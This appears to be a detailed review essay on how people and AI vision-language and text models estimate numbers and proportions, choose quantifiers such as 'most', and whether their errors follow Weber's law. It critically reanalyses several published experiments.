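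In the 2014 study, Cicchini and colleagues estimated that relying on previous arrays cut total error by about a third for adults under divided attention, compared with an observer who had the same noise but no memory. They did not take this as proof that people do it to reduce error, since the dependence could be simple inertia, like the inertia that makes people respond faster to something they have just seen. Their model also predicted about 1.7 times the total error they measured, which they took to suggest that people rely on previous arrays as if their impressions were noisier than they are.

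If the noise stayed the same, the formula predicts that tripling the width of the range would multiply the prior variance by nine and raise a slope of 0.5 to 0.9. In people, however, the noise also grows with the range. When participants in *Endogenous precision of the number sense* estimated 60 dots, their answers had a standard deviation of 4.2 if the arrays ranged from 50 to 70, 6.8 if they ranged from 40 to 80, and 8.4 if they ranged from 30 to 90. In the best-fitting model, the variance of the internal noise grew in proportion to the width of the range, so tripling the width would raise a slope of 0.5 only to about 0.75. Slopes, like Weber fractions, are therefore hard to compare across experiments with different ranges.

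### Two other ways to get a flat slope

Errors on a bounded scale can also produce a slope below 1, so such a slope does not by itself show that people are combining an impression with a prior. Anobile and colleagues give the example of an array of 100 dots that looks like 130 to a participant whose number line ends at 100. The participant can only mark 100, but if the array looked like 70, they could mark 70. Errors therefore pull the average answer down near the top of the scale and up near the bottom.

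Random guessing has a similar effect. Suppose a participant guesses on a share g of trials, perhaps after looking away, and the guesses average c whatever the array. The rest of the answers are right on average. Then

average answer = (1 − g) × true value + g × c

and the slope is 1 − g. A participant who guesses on 21% of trials has a slope of 0.79, the same as the Bayesian observer above.

The three causes affect the scatter of the answers differently. The figures below assume a scale from 0 to 100, noise of 15 and guesses spread evenly over the scale. Each row shows the effect of one cause alone.

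| Cause | Average answer to 50 | Average answer to 70 | Average answer to 90 | Scatter at 50 | Scatter at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50 | 65.8 | 81.6 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Bounded scale | 50 | 69.9 | 87.7 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| 21% guesses | 50 | 65.8 | 81.6 | 18.8 | 24.9 |

A bounded scale bends the ends of the response line but leaves the middle almost straight. Answers to an array of 70, for example, hardly change, because few impressions of 70 exceed the upper limit of 100. The prior and the guesses give identical averages, so telling them apart requires the full set of answers. For an array of 90, the prior shifts the whole cluster of answers down to about 82. Guessing leaves most answers clustered around 90 and scatters the rest over the scale, so the median, at about 86, falls less than the mean.

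An experimenter can also change one thing at a time. Letting people answer well beyond the range of the arrays removes the effect of a bounded scale. Making the arrays harder to see should strengthen a prior's pull, although it may also make people guess more. Moving the range of the arrays while keeping the response scale fixed should shift the value that a prior pulls estimates toward, but not guesses spread evenly across the scale. Guesses based on recently seen arrays would also shift, so the experimenter still has to examine the full distribution of answers to distinguish them from the effect of a prior.

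Hollingworth's first experiment comes close to that design. All 30 squares stayed on the wall while the range of the test squares shifted, so the ends of the response scale cannot explain why the error for the 7 cm square changed direction. The effect of the previous array in the number-line studies also counts against a bounded scale or purely random guessing as a full explanation, because neither depends on earlier trials. The colour experiment is strong evidence against a logarithmic scale for colour, but it is less decisive about these two explanations, because extra noise at one end of a line would also push more impressions past that end and could make people guess more often there.

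A bounded response scale affects some human data. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, the slider covered exactly the range of the arrays, and answers were less scattered near the ends than in the middle. Part of that narrowing probably comes from the slider, although a Bayesian observer who knows the limits of the range would show it too. The noise also grew with the width of the range, which needs another explanation because a similar experiment found the same growth with a fixed slider from 25 to 95. Candia and colleagues had students mark the number of dots on a line from 0 to 130, and the quick answers were compressed over the full range but not among arrays of up to 100. A bounded scale could compress answers above 100, but so could a prior combined with noise that grows with number.

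People also guess occasionally. When participants in *Endogenous precision of the number sense* chose which of two series of numerals had the higher average, the models fitted better if they allowed for some random choices. Guessing may matter more in children. In Kim and Opfer's data, five- and six-year-olds' first placements were so scattered that the best-fitting curve was nearly flat. Cicchini and colleagues attribute this to a strong pull from the middle of the line, but children who did not yet understand the task would produce much the same averages. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) raise the same problem for AI models in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, because a straight line with a slope below 1 also fits an observer who drifts toward any fixed anchor.

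### Judging proportions

People who estimate what share of a mixed array is black often answer too high when the share is small and too low when it is large. They know before the first trial that a share lies between 0% and 100%, so they can start with a prior centred on 50%. With noise of 10 percentage points and the same prior as before, the slope is 0.89, and a true share of 10% gets an average answer of about 14%.

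When people make decisions that involve probabilities, they similarly tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, which gives an S-shaped curve. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes recent work that traces such distortions to noisy internal representations, which people may combine with prior expectations. This is only indirect evidence about how people judge mixed arrays of dots, because weighing a probability in a decision is a different task.

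Proportion judgements can also drift toward 50% with no prior and no noise. Suppose a person estimates the black dots and the white dots separately and then works out the share. If each estimate follows the power function that describes underestimation of large arrays, with an exponent b below 1, the judged share for a true share p is

judged share = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

When b is 0.85, a true share of 10% is estimated as about 13%, and a true share of 90% as about 87%. People underestimate the more numerous colour by a larger proportion, so its estimated share is too low.

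The two explanations predict almost the same error at 10%, but their predictions would differ in an experiment that used a narrower range of shares, such as 10% to 40%. An observer who has learned that range has a prior centred on 25%, and with noise of 10 points should judge a true 35% to be about 29%. An observer who compares two compressed estimates should still answer about 37%, because the range does not affect that comparison.

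When the total is fixed, people can estimate a colour's share by judging that colour alone. Ordinary underestimation would then lower their answers for large shares without raising those for small ones. To test for this, an experimenter could ask some participants for the share of black and others for the share of white. The two average answers should add up to about 100% if people compare the colours, and to less if they judge only one.

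Errors sometimes alternate between too high and too low more than once across the scale, and reference points can produce this pattern. Many people can see at once whether black covers less or more than half of an array. If they then judge where the share lies between 0% and 50%, or between 50% and 100%, the same distortion occurs within each half. With b again at 0.85, a true 40% becomes about 38% for an observer who uses the halfway point and about 41% for one who doesn't. A true 60% becomes about 62% for the first observer and 59% for the second. The observer who uses the halfway point is correct at 25%, 50% and 75%, and the error changes sign at each of those shares.

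Reference points may also matter for number lines. Anobile and colleagues mention Barth and Paladino's proposal that people place a number by judging proportions relative to the ends and centre of the line. A single response slope would hide most of this, because an observer whose errors follow a repeating pattern can have a slope close to 1 and still be consistently wrong at 40% and 60%. The errors at each true share are therefore more informative.

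## People and models judging the same arrays of squares and circles

Quantifiers are words such as "some", "many" and "most" that describe a quantity without giving a number. Choosing one for a picture requires some idea of how many things it shows. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle, 2024) compared the words that people and vision-language models use for images. The models differed most from people when choosing a quantifier for a scene of animals and other objects.

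Pezzelle, Bernardi and Piazza had already collected the human answers in *Probing the Mental Representation of Quantifiers* (2018). Thirty Italian speakers each viewed 340 scenes for one second apiece. Each scene contained 3 to 20 objects, a mix of animals and artefacts such as a basketball. After each scene, participants clicked one of nine quantifiers to say how many of the objects were animals. On average, animals made up 26% of the objects when participants chose "few", 44% for "some", 64% for "many" and 69% for "most". The words kept a clear order, but neighbouring ones overlapped a great deal. The percentages that people called "many" had a standard deviation of 14 points, and their average was only five points below the average for "most".

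The models in the 2024 comparison also failed to count the animals, and Testoni and colleagues suggested that the models chose quantifiers poorly because they were bad at estimating and comparing quantities. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Vague quantification and object representation in humans vs. Large Vision Language Models*, argued that there might be other reasons. They cited research in which people's use of quantifiers draws on the approximate number system, independently of counting with number words. If so, a model that counts badly could still choose quantifiers well, and poor choices might instead come from attaching the wrong meaning to the words.

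### One image, two questions

To separate these possibilities, Montero and colleagues asked two questions about each image in a study they released in November 2025 and extended in March 2026. Each image held N black squares and 100 − N white circles, scattered without overlap on a 512-by-512-pixel canvas. Every shape was 25 pixels wide. The observer completed the sentence "… objects are squares" with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and also picked the approximate proportion of squares from ten bands, from 0%–10% to 91%–100%.

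An experimenter needs the observer's percentage estimate as well as the quantifier to tell a misjudged share from a misused word. If an observer sees 90 squares, reports 51%–60% and says "most", they have misjudged the share but chosen a word that fits their estimate. An observer who reports 21%–30% and says "most" has misused the word, regardless of what the image showed.

The researchers recruited 240 people online, 40 for each of six languages: English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan. Each person gave 19 responses, 4,560 in total. To get a similar amount of data from the models, the researchers ran each one 40 times per language. The first version of the study covered two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-4o sometimes replied "I don't know", and the researchers left out those 349 responses, nearly 8% of its total. If these were mainly for images it would have judged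 poorly, leaving them out overstates its performance. The 2026 version added Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, which are instruct models like GPT-4o, and GLM-4.6V, a thinking model like o4-mini.

The options appeared in random order. Models sometimes favour an option for its position in a list, but a bias towards the fifth option would not make a model favour the band around 50%, because that band could appear anywhere in the list.

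Montero and colleagues report neither the values of N nor any time limit for people. If people could look for as long as they liked, some of them may have counted. At the speed of the younger adults in *Aging and Visual Counting*, counting twenty squares takes about seven seconds. An image with 80 squares has only twenty circles, so anyone who realised that the total was always 100 could count the circles and subtract. Counting is therefore quickest at the two ends of the scale, where answers have the most influence on the slope of a fitted line. The line fitted to people's answers in this study may be steeper than it would be if they had only glanced at the images.

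### How closely the answers followed the true share

In the first version, people were the most accurate, followed by o4-mini and then GPT-4o. GPT-4o showed what Montero and colleagues call "a clear preference for middle values", which flattened its response line.

They did not report slopes in that version, but their other figures can be used to estimate how the slopes differed. GPT-4o's fitted line was 17.28 percentage points above people's for an image with no squares and 2.80 points below for an image with the average number of squares. If that average was about 50, GPT-4o's line fell about 20 points relative to people's over that range, so its slope was about 0.40 points per square lower. The line for o4-mini was 1.16 points below people's at zero squares and 8.08 below at the average, so under the same assumption its slope was about 0.14 lower.

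The two lines cross at about 43 squares. GPT-4o chose higher proportions than people did for images with fewer squares than that, and lower proportions for images with more. Montero and colleagues took the figure of 17.28 to mean that GPT-4o chose higher proportions than people did, but this is true only of the images with fewer squares.

The figures also show why an average over all images is a poor guide. At the average number of squares, GPT-4o was closer to people than o4-mini was, although its answers tracked the number of squares much less closely. If the images are spread evenly around 50 squares, an observer who always answers 50% is right on average without looking at the images. GPT-4o behaved partly like this observer, which is visible only in the slope.

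The 2026 version compares slopes directly. The slope was 0.112 lower for thinking models than for people, and 0.442 lower for instruct models than for people. Montero and colleagues later give 0.330 as the difference between people and instruct models. This appears to be a slip, because 0.330 is the difference between thinking and instruct models (0.442 − 0.112).

Instruct models underestimated shares above 50%, yet their line had a higher intercept than people's, meaning a higher predicted answer for an image with no squares. The intercept was about 10 points higher. These two results are compatible because the intercept describes only the left end of the line. For an image with N squares, the gap between the two lines is

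instruct answer − human answer = 10 − 0.442 × N

Instruct models start out answering 10 points higher than people, but this gap shrinks by 0.442 points with each added square and reaches zero at about 23 squares. Above that number, the models answer lower than people, by a growing margin.

| Squares in the image | Instruct answer minus human answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10 |
| 10 | +6 |
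| 23 | 0 |
| 50 | −12 |
| 75 | −23 |
| 90 | −30 |

If people's average answers were exactly right, instruct models' answers would average about 16% for 10 squares, 38% for 50 and 60% for 90.

Instruct models as a group were 12 points below people at 50 squares, so they combined a shallow slope with a general tendency to answer low. A pull toward the middle alone would have left their answers about right at 50. GPT-4o fits that pattern much better, since its line crossed people's at about 43.

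Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 must account for the difference. If the three models contributed equally to the group's line and GPT-4o gave the same answers in both versions, the other two averaged about 17 points below people at 50 squares. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o favoured middle values, but much weaker evidence that instruct models in general do.

The wording of the question may explain some of the low answers. The "approximate proportion of squares in the image" could mean the share of the shapes that are squares or the share of the picture that squares cover. Ninety squares of this size cover only 21% of the canvas, so an observer who sometimes took the second meaning would give answers that rose too slowly and fell far short for large N. The fitted lines cannot show whether any model did this, but the individual answers would, because a model that did would answer 21%–30%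 for some images with 90 squares.

Guessing and the limits of the response scale can also flatten a model's line, as they can a person's. Random guesses would leave the average near 50% for an even mix, so they alone would not explain why instruct models' estimates were so low at 50 squares.

### Misjudging the share or misusing the word

People used the four quantifiers in the expected order, with "a few" for the smallest reported shares, then "some", "many" and "most". Catalan speakers were the exception, since as a group they used the words for "a few" and "some" over the same range. In the first version of the study, o4-mini followed the usual order in most languages, including Catalan, so it did not match the Catalan speakers. GPT-4o followed no clear order in any of the six languages.

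The most striking difference was in the use of "most". People used it most often for shares of 91%–100%, while instruct models used it most often for 51%–60%. This doesn't show that instruct models understand "most" as "slightly more than half", because Montero and colleagues plotted each word against the share that the observer reported, not the true share. An observer can use "most" often for a band only if they often report shares in that band, and instruct models reported large shares too rarely for that.

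Suppose an observer says "most" whenever their reported share is above 50%, and their reported shares follow the instruct line above, again assuming that people are right on average. This observer reports more than 50% only for images with at least 72 squares. Images with 72 to 90 squares all fall in the 51%–60% band, and those with more than 90 fall in higher bands. Misjudged shares alone would therefore make "most" peak at 51%–60%, even for an observer who knows exactly what the word means.

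GPT-4o chose "most" for nearly every share of squares it reported, from about 10% up to 100%. By the standard definition, "most objects are squares" is true only if squares outnumber the other shapes. GPT-4o therefore contradicted itself when it reported a share of 21%–30% and said "most". Misjudging the share cannot fully explain its errors, which came partly from how it used the word.

o4-mini used "most" only when it reported a share above half, as the definition requires, and its reported shares followed the actual share of squares fairly closely. Yet in the first version, both models used the word most often in bands between 41% and 60%. Misjudgement explains less of this for o4-mini, so it probably did use "most" more readily than people for narrow majorities. According to *A framework to study individual differences in meaning representations*, people associate "most" with higher percentages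 than "more than half", although formal logic treats the two as the same.

The human peak for "most" at 91%–100% depends on the words available. Participants in Pezzelle and colleagues' experiment could also choose "almost all" and "all", which they used for average shares of 80% and 99%. They used "most" for an average share of 69%. People in the later study had only four words, and "most" was the best of these for an image with 95 squares. Adding "almost all" to the list would probably lower the human peak and bring it closer to the models' peak, without changing what anyone understands by "most".

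Both models had the most trouble with "many" in the first version. Each used it differently from people in all six languages, which surprised Montero and colleagues because "many" is logically no more complex than "most". A likely reason is that both words can be true of the same array, as when 70 of the 100 shapes are squares, and the choice between them is then largely a matter of habit. The Italian speakers in the 2018 study strongly preferred "most" in such cases, choosing it 2,110 times against 770 for "many". A model that understood both words but had a slightly different preference would produce very different counts.

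Montero and colleagues also looked for the cause in how a model represents the words. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. They measured how closely the embeddings of sentences such as "Most objects are squares" pointed in the same direction as those of sentences such as "11%–20% of objects are squares", where 1 means exactly the same direction. If the embeddings captured the quantities, "a few" should be closest to the low percentages and "most" to the high ones.

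The differences were small and irregular. In English, "a few" scored between 0.64 and 0.69 across the ten percentage sentences, and "most" scored between 0.67 and 0.77. In Italian, "many" was closest to three of the four bands between 40% and 80%, but not to the one from 50% to 60%. Montero and colleagues suggest that this blurred pattern could explain why GPT-4o used "most" almost everywhere.

The similarity scores from text-embedding-3-large are weak evidence for that explanation, because it is a separate model that handles only text and took no part in the image task. The sentences also share the words "objects are squares", which is likely to make all the scores high and similar. Pezzelle and colleagues ran a human version of this test, asking 33 people to rate how similar pairs of quantifiers were in meaning, without pictures. The ratings gave an ordered scale much like the one from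 the image task, with finer distinctions among the words for small quantities. Running the same test on GPT-4o would require asking it for the ratings.

### Evidence for an approximate number system in models

Montero and colleagues conclude that models differ from people partly because of "differences in their approximate number systems". The models reported different shares than people did, but this does not show that the models have an approximate number system.

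Because the total is fixed at 100, the effects of number and proportion can't be separated. Pezzelle and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the total, so that animals could make up 20% of a scene as one of five objects or two of ten. With this design, experimenters can test whether answers follow the number of items, the proportion, or a mixture of the two.

People and models could also have based their answers on area, as in dot comparisons, because all the squares were the same size. A square covers more than a circle of the same width, so an observer who compared black area with white would see an even mix as 56% black and would give slightly high answers throughout. Comparing areas cannot explain why instruct models answered low, but it can produce good answers, so good answers from people or models are not evidence of a sense of number.

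Montero and colleagues describe known biases in the human number sense, such as the effects of spacing, density and size on how many items people think they see. Their images kept size constant and scattered the shapes at random, and the study did not compare clumped and spread-out arrays. It therefore does not show whether models share those biases. Testing for them would have given more specific evidence than the overall accuracy of the models' answers.

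The statistical analysis is also a problem, because the regression treated each of more than 13,000 responses as an independent observation and counted 40 runs of a model like answers from 40 people. People differ in how they use these words. Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024), in *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, found four subgroups among their participants. In Going Romance's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Montero's team reports that some Spanish, Italian and Catalan speakers rank "a few" below "some", others rank it above, and others rank the two equally.

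Forty runs of GPT-4o contain no such differences between individuals. The researchers also set its temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable output each time. The runs could differ because the options and images came in a different order, but otherwise they were close to forty copies of one observer. Averaging them gives a precise estimate of GPT-4o's answers to these images but doesn't measure how much models vary.

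In the worst case, the 40 runs were identical and the true standard errors were √40, or about 6.3, times the published ones. The standard error at zero squares would then be about 2.5 points for both GPT-4o and o4-mini, instead of the published 0.395 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's excess of 17.28 points would still be far too large to be due to chance, but o4-mini's shortfall of 1.16 points could easily be noise. The main finding about GPT-4o therefore holds, but the smaller differences between people and models need an analysis that takes the repetition into account.

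The comparison between thinking and instruct models includes two models of one kind and three of the other. These models come from different developers and differ in size, training data and how they process images. Any of these could affect the slope, which makes it harder to say what causes the differences between the groups. More runs would measure the same five models more precisely but would not separate these causes. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they reason before answering would be a much better test.

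The choice of models also limits how far the results apply today. GPT-4o and o4-mini are several generations old, and in tests by Jia and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave reliable exact counts up to about 150 dots. A model that counts this well should be able to count 100 shapes on a plain canvas and produce a slope close to 1. This would not be evidence of an approximate number system either, because exact counting produces no approximate errors to examine.

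The size of the errors at each number of squares would be the most informative evidence. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.14 who judges only the squares would pick the correct band about 69% of the time for 35 squares, where the internal estimate has a standard deviation of 4.9. For 85 squares, the standard deviation rises to 11.9 and the success rate falls to about 33%. If the same person instead estimated the 15 circles and subtracted that estimate from 100, the success rate would be about 98%.

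An observer with a human-like number sense should make more errors as the number of squares increases, or the most errors near an even mix if they judge whichever shape is rarer. A model that repeats a few answers would follow neither pattern and would be right mainly when the true share matched one of those answers. Both kinds of observer and the model could have the same response slope. The bands make the test less sensitive because they hide errors too small to cross a boundary, but with 40 runs per language the pattern should still be visible for each model. Montero and colleagues fitted lines to the answers and did not analyse how the scatter changed with the number of squares.

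## Do model errors follow Weber's law?

If a model judges number the way people do at a glance, its accuracy in a comparison task should depend on the ratio between the sizes of the two sets, and its errors in an estimation task should grow in proportion to the number shown. Researchers have mostly studied comparison in small networks trained for that one task, and estimation in general-purpose vision-language models.

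### Networks trained to judge "most"

Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, trained a network called FiLM to classify captions as true or false of an image. The training set had about 100,000 images, each with up to 15 coloured shapes and five captions. The test images contained only two kinds of shape, such as red and blue squares, and the captions stated that more than half or less than half were of one kind, so judging them amounted to comparing the sizes of two sets.

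With the shapes placed at random, accuracy fell from 100% at a ratio of 1:2 to 94% at 4:5 and 85% at 7:8. From 4:5 onward, the two sets always differed by one shape, since larger multiples of these ratios would have exceeded the limit of 15. If the network's uncertainty had been the same for small and large sets, accuracy would have stayed level over these ratios. The fall is therefore evidence that uncertainty grew with number.

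Kuhnle and Copestake added images with up to 21 shapes and looked for the ratio at which accuracy dropped to 75%. It was about 1.11 when the two kinds of shape were scattered or paired, and 1.16 when they lay on opposite sides of the image. They give 1.14 for people. These ratios correspond to Weber fractions (w) of about 0.11, 0.15 and 0.14. Shrinking the more numerous shapes, so that both kinds covered the same area, lowered accuracy only slightly, so the network did not rely mainly on area.

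The network may have done poorly on close ratios partly because its training data contained few of them. Kuhnle and Copestake reply that a second network, trained only on captions about halves, had far more training on the test question but did no better overall. However, both networks were trained on the same kind of pictures, few of which showed nearly equal sets, so the shortage of close ratios could still explain part of the decline.

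*Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'* (O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) followed a human experiment more closely. In that experiment, Pietroski and colleagues (2009) showed people blue and yellow dots for 200 milliseconds and asked whether most were yellow. The 2019 study trained networks on 18,000 similar images of up to 22 dots. Some of the networks were convolutional, which means they passed the whole image through a fixed series of layers. Others took a series of small glimpses, somewhat like eye movements. The table gives Weber fractions for people and for the two networks that behaved most like them.

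| Layout of the dots | People | Seven-layer network | Network with 24 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | about 0.3 | 0.363 | 0.524 |
| Scattered in two-colour pairs | about 0.3 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
| Two columns, colours mixed | about 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| Two columns, one per colour | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

The networks differed most from people on columns with mixed colours. People can compare column lengths when each colour has its own column, but not when the colours are mixed. The networks did well on both kinds of column. For 7 dots against 8, a Weber fraction of 0.3 gives 62% correct answers and one of 0.047 gives 98%, so the seven-layer network must have relied on some regularity that people do not use in a fifth of a second.

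The seven-layer network's resemblance to people on scattered dots also seems to come from its limits. Deeper convolutional networks, with 9 to 13 layers, had Weber fractions below 0.1 on every layout and made almost no errors on columns. Even for the seven-layer network, the Weber curve explained only 58% of the variation in accuracy on scattered pairs.

Both studies show that a network can become sensitive to ratio without being designed to. But these networks were trained on the task over thousands of trials with the correct answers supplied, so their results are weak evidence of how a vision-language model without such training would judge dot arrays.

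### Comparing quantities in words

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, gave text-only language models pairs of expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" and asked which was larger. The 1,500 pairs covered six ratios from 1.05 to 3. Llama-3-8B had an estimated Weber fraction of 0.201, within the human range, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.039 to 0.360. For Qwen-2.5-7B the estimate was 0.179, with an interval from 0.037 to 1.533. Mistral-7B had a Weber fraction of 0.529, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did.

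Llama's accuracy also rose much less with ratio than Weber's law predicts. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama was right 75% of the time at the smaller ratio and 89% at the larger. It was therefore better than this observer at close comparisons and worse at easy ones, a difference that a single Weber fraction near the human average doesn't show.

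The models saw no images, so these results are not evidence about seeing. Someone could be good at comparing expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" but bad at comparing arrays of dots, or the reverse. Llama was right 99.9% of the time when the quantities appeared as digits, so most of its errors probably came from interpreting the expressions. Cacioli also examined how the models represent numbers internally, which is a separate question from how well they compare them.

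### The missing comparison test

No published study seems to have shown pairs of dot arrays at controlled ratios to current vision-language models and estimated a Weber fraction from their choices, although several studies have done something similar.

*VisNumBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions about visual quantities. On questions about the number of items, the highest model score was 58% for computer-generated images and 84% for real-world images, while people scored 96% and 98%. These scores cover both comparisons and other tasks, such as choosing the range that contains the right number, so they don't show whether close ratios caused the models' errors.

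Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs*, tested how models read charts and included an experiment based on Weber's law that used clouds of points. They scored models by how far their numerical answers were from the truth, which does not give the share of correct choices at each ratio. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) fits curves to GPT-5.5's estimates of visual magnitudes and explicitly does not address whether the model can tell two close values apart. For their mixed arrays, Montero and colleagues asked for a percentage or a quantifier, not a choice between two sets.

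A researcher could run the missing experiment simply by showing a model 7 dots against 8, then 14 against 16, then 28 against 32. Weber's law predicts the same accuracy for all three pairs. A model that counts exactly up to some limit would be perfect on the small pairs and much worse when both sets exceeded that limit. The strongest models count accurately past 100, so testing them would require much larger arrays.

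### Naming up to twenty objects

Testolin and colleagues showed seven models images of 1 to 10 apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects and asked how many there were. They used 50 images for each number and kind of object. They compared each model's answers with those of a simulated ideal human observer, which is always right up to four and estimates larger numbers with a Weber fraction of 0.15. The last column of the table is the correlation between the two sets of answers, based on how often each answer was given for each true number.

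| Model | Exact answers | Average relative error | Correlation with ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 89% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82% | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V | 74% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Pro | 60% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA | 37% | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| BLIP-2 | 29% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| ViLT | 28% | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The high correlations are weak evidence of a human-like number sense. If the ideal observer rounds its estimates to whole numbers, a machine that counted perfectly would correlate with it at about 0.82, because the observer's estimates are exact up to four and centre on the right answer after that. Most of a correlation of 0.9 could therefore come from being roughly right, whatever the pattern of errors.

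The larger Qwen model was much more precise than the simulated person. Even if it made no mistakes up to four, it must have named at least 82% of sets of 5 to 10 correctly to reach 89% overall, while the ideal observer would name only about 36% of those sets correctly. Qwen's answers to larger sets were far too accurate for human-like estimation, so Testolin and colleagues' conclusion that current models "cannot count at all" seems too strong for it. GPT-4V was wrong on about a quarter of images, and its average relative error of 0.13 means that its wrong answers were off by about half the true number on average, compared with less than a fifth for the ideal observer's.

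The models' errors also depended on the kind of object, whereas people's sense of number works in much the same way for apples and dots. GPT-4V overestimated dots but had no consistent bias for the other objects. Gemini Pro underestimated everything except clip-art, which it overestimated. The weakest models, ViLT and BLIP-2, often repeated answers such as 4 or 6, and ViLT's answers for one kind of object could be almost unrelated to its answers for another.

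In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, an earlier version of the study, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) tested Weber's law more directly. They plotted the logarithm of the spread of answers against the logarithm of the average answer. If the spread grows in proportion to the average, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. GPT-4V's slope was 0.98 for people, 1.07 for butterflies, 1.23 for clip-art and 0.73 for dots. Only the slope for dots differed significantly from 1. The spread followed no regular pattern for most objects with Gemini Pro and for all objects with BLIP-2.

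GPT-4V's slopes are the best evidence in this study for Weber-like errors, but each line was fitted to very few points. The range stopped at 10, and the researchers had to drop small numbers for which the model made no errors. With so few points, a slope can be far from 1 without differing significantly from it, as with clip-art. Even a slope of 0.73 would not clearly distinguish GPT-4V from people, because Testolin and McClelland found that the spread of human estimates also grows more slowly than their average.

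Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, extended the range to 20 objects. GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were very accurate up to about five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six. The researchers compared this pattern with the limits of human subitizing and attributed the drop to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object when many objects share features. In line with this explanation, the models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike.

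However, the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving the total, so they were listing objects, not judging the number at a glance. Distinctive objects are easier to list without skipping or repeating any, which could produce the same advantage. Different kinds of observer could also give fewer exact answers above five objects. The ideal human observer would be exactly right about half the time for five objects and a quarter of the time for ten, but a careless counter could show a similar decline. Campbell and colleagues analysed only the share of correct counts, which is not enough to distinguish these observers.

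### Up to 100 objects

Fu and colleagues tested a much wider range, from 1 to 100 objects. LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3-8B and two versions of Qwen3-VL did much better than the other three models. As a group, these four were right on 94.94% of images with 1 to 4 objects, 85.56% with 5 to 20 and 52.15% with 20 to 100. Their average relative error rose from 0.02 to 0.04 and then to 0.17.

Weber's law is compatible with accuracy that falls as numbers grow, but not with relative error that rises. If the standard deviation of an observer's estimates is w × n, where w is the Weber fraction and n is the number of items, the average miss is about 0.8 × w × n. As a fraction of n, that is 0.8 × w, which is the same for every number. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.14 should therefore miss by about 11% on average, whether the array holds 10 dots or 100.

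That calculation assumes the observer can answer with any number, but the models had to choose from a list, probably of the twelve numbers in the images. From 11 to 74, each option (11, 18, 29, 46 and 74) is about 60% larger than the one before, so many wrong estimates would still lead to the right option. The next table shows the expected results for an observer who subitizes up to four, has a Weber fraction of 0.14 beyond that, and always picks the option nearest to their estimate.

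| Objects in the image | Stronger models: accuracy | Stronger models: relative error | Weber observer: accuracy | Weber observer: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 95% | 0.02 | 100% | 0 |
| 5–20 | 86% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.05 |
| 20–100 | 52% | 0.17 | 85% | 0.05 |

For 5 to 20 objects, the stronger models resemble an observer who follows Weber's law, but for larger arrays they do not. Because the answer options are spaced by ratio, such an observer should be about equally accurate in both ranges. To match the models' accuracy, the observer would need a Weber fraction of about 0.13 for the smaller arrays and 0.35 for the larger ones. The list of options therefore doesn't explain why the models' relative error rose, and their precision worsened faster with number than Weber's law predicts.

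The models' errors on large arrays were still smaller than random guessing would produce. For arrays of 29 to 100, wrong answers picked at random from the list would miss by about 85% of the true number on average. The stronger models' wrong answers missed by about 35% on average, close to one step down the list, such as choosing 46 for 74 (a miss of 38%). Their answers seem to have reflected the rough size of the array, though less precisely than people's estimates do. The 35% figure is an average over four models, so it could also combine accurate answers from some models with poor ones from others.

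The answer options also make it harder to tell whether the models share the human tendency to underestimate large arrays. For arrays of more than 50 objects, all seven models' average answers were too low, but only two of the twelve options, 74 and 100, are above 50. For 100 objects, every mistake is an underestimate because the list has no higher number. Guessing also lowers the average for both arrays. The twelve options average 25, so random guesses would be 49 too low on average for 74 objects and 75 too low for 100. An observer who guessed on a fifth of images and was otherwise right would average about 64 for 74 objects and 85 for 100.

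Some of the underestimation may still be real. The nine models that Jia and colleagues tested could answer with any number, and they also mostly underestimated arrays beyond their limit. The data from Fu and colleagues cannot show how much of the shortfall came from the models and how much from the list.

### Size and spacing

In the basic images, every object was the same size, so more objects also covered more area. Fu and colleagues made a second set in which the total area stayed constant. If the models had relied on total area, their accuracy should have fallen. Accuracy instead rose from 77.8% to 79.1% in the stronger group and by 12 percentage points in the weaker group.

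This rules out total area as the main basis for the stronger models' answers, but it doesn't show that they responded to number alone. A single object now had 100 times the area of each object in an array of 100, so the size of one object was enough to determine the number. The weaker models may have used that clue, or they may have found the larger objects easier to see.

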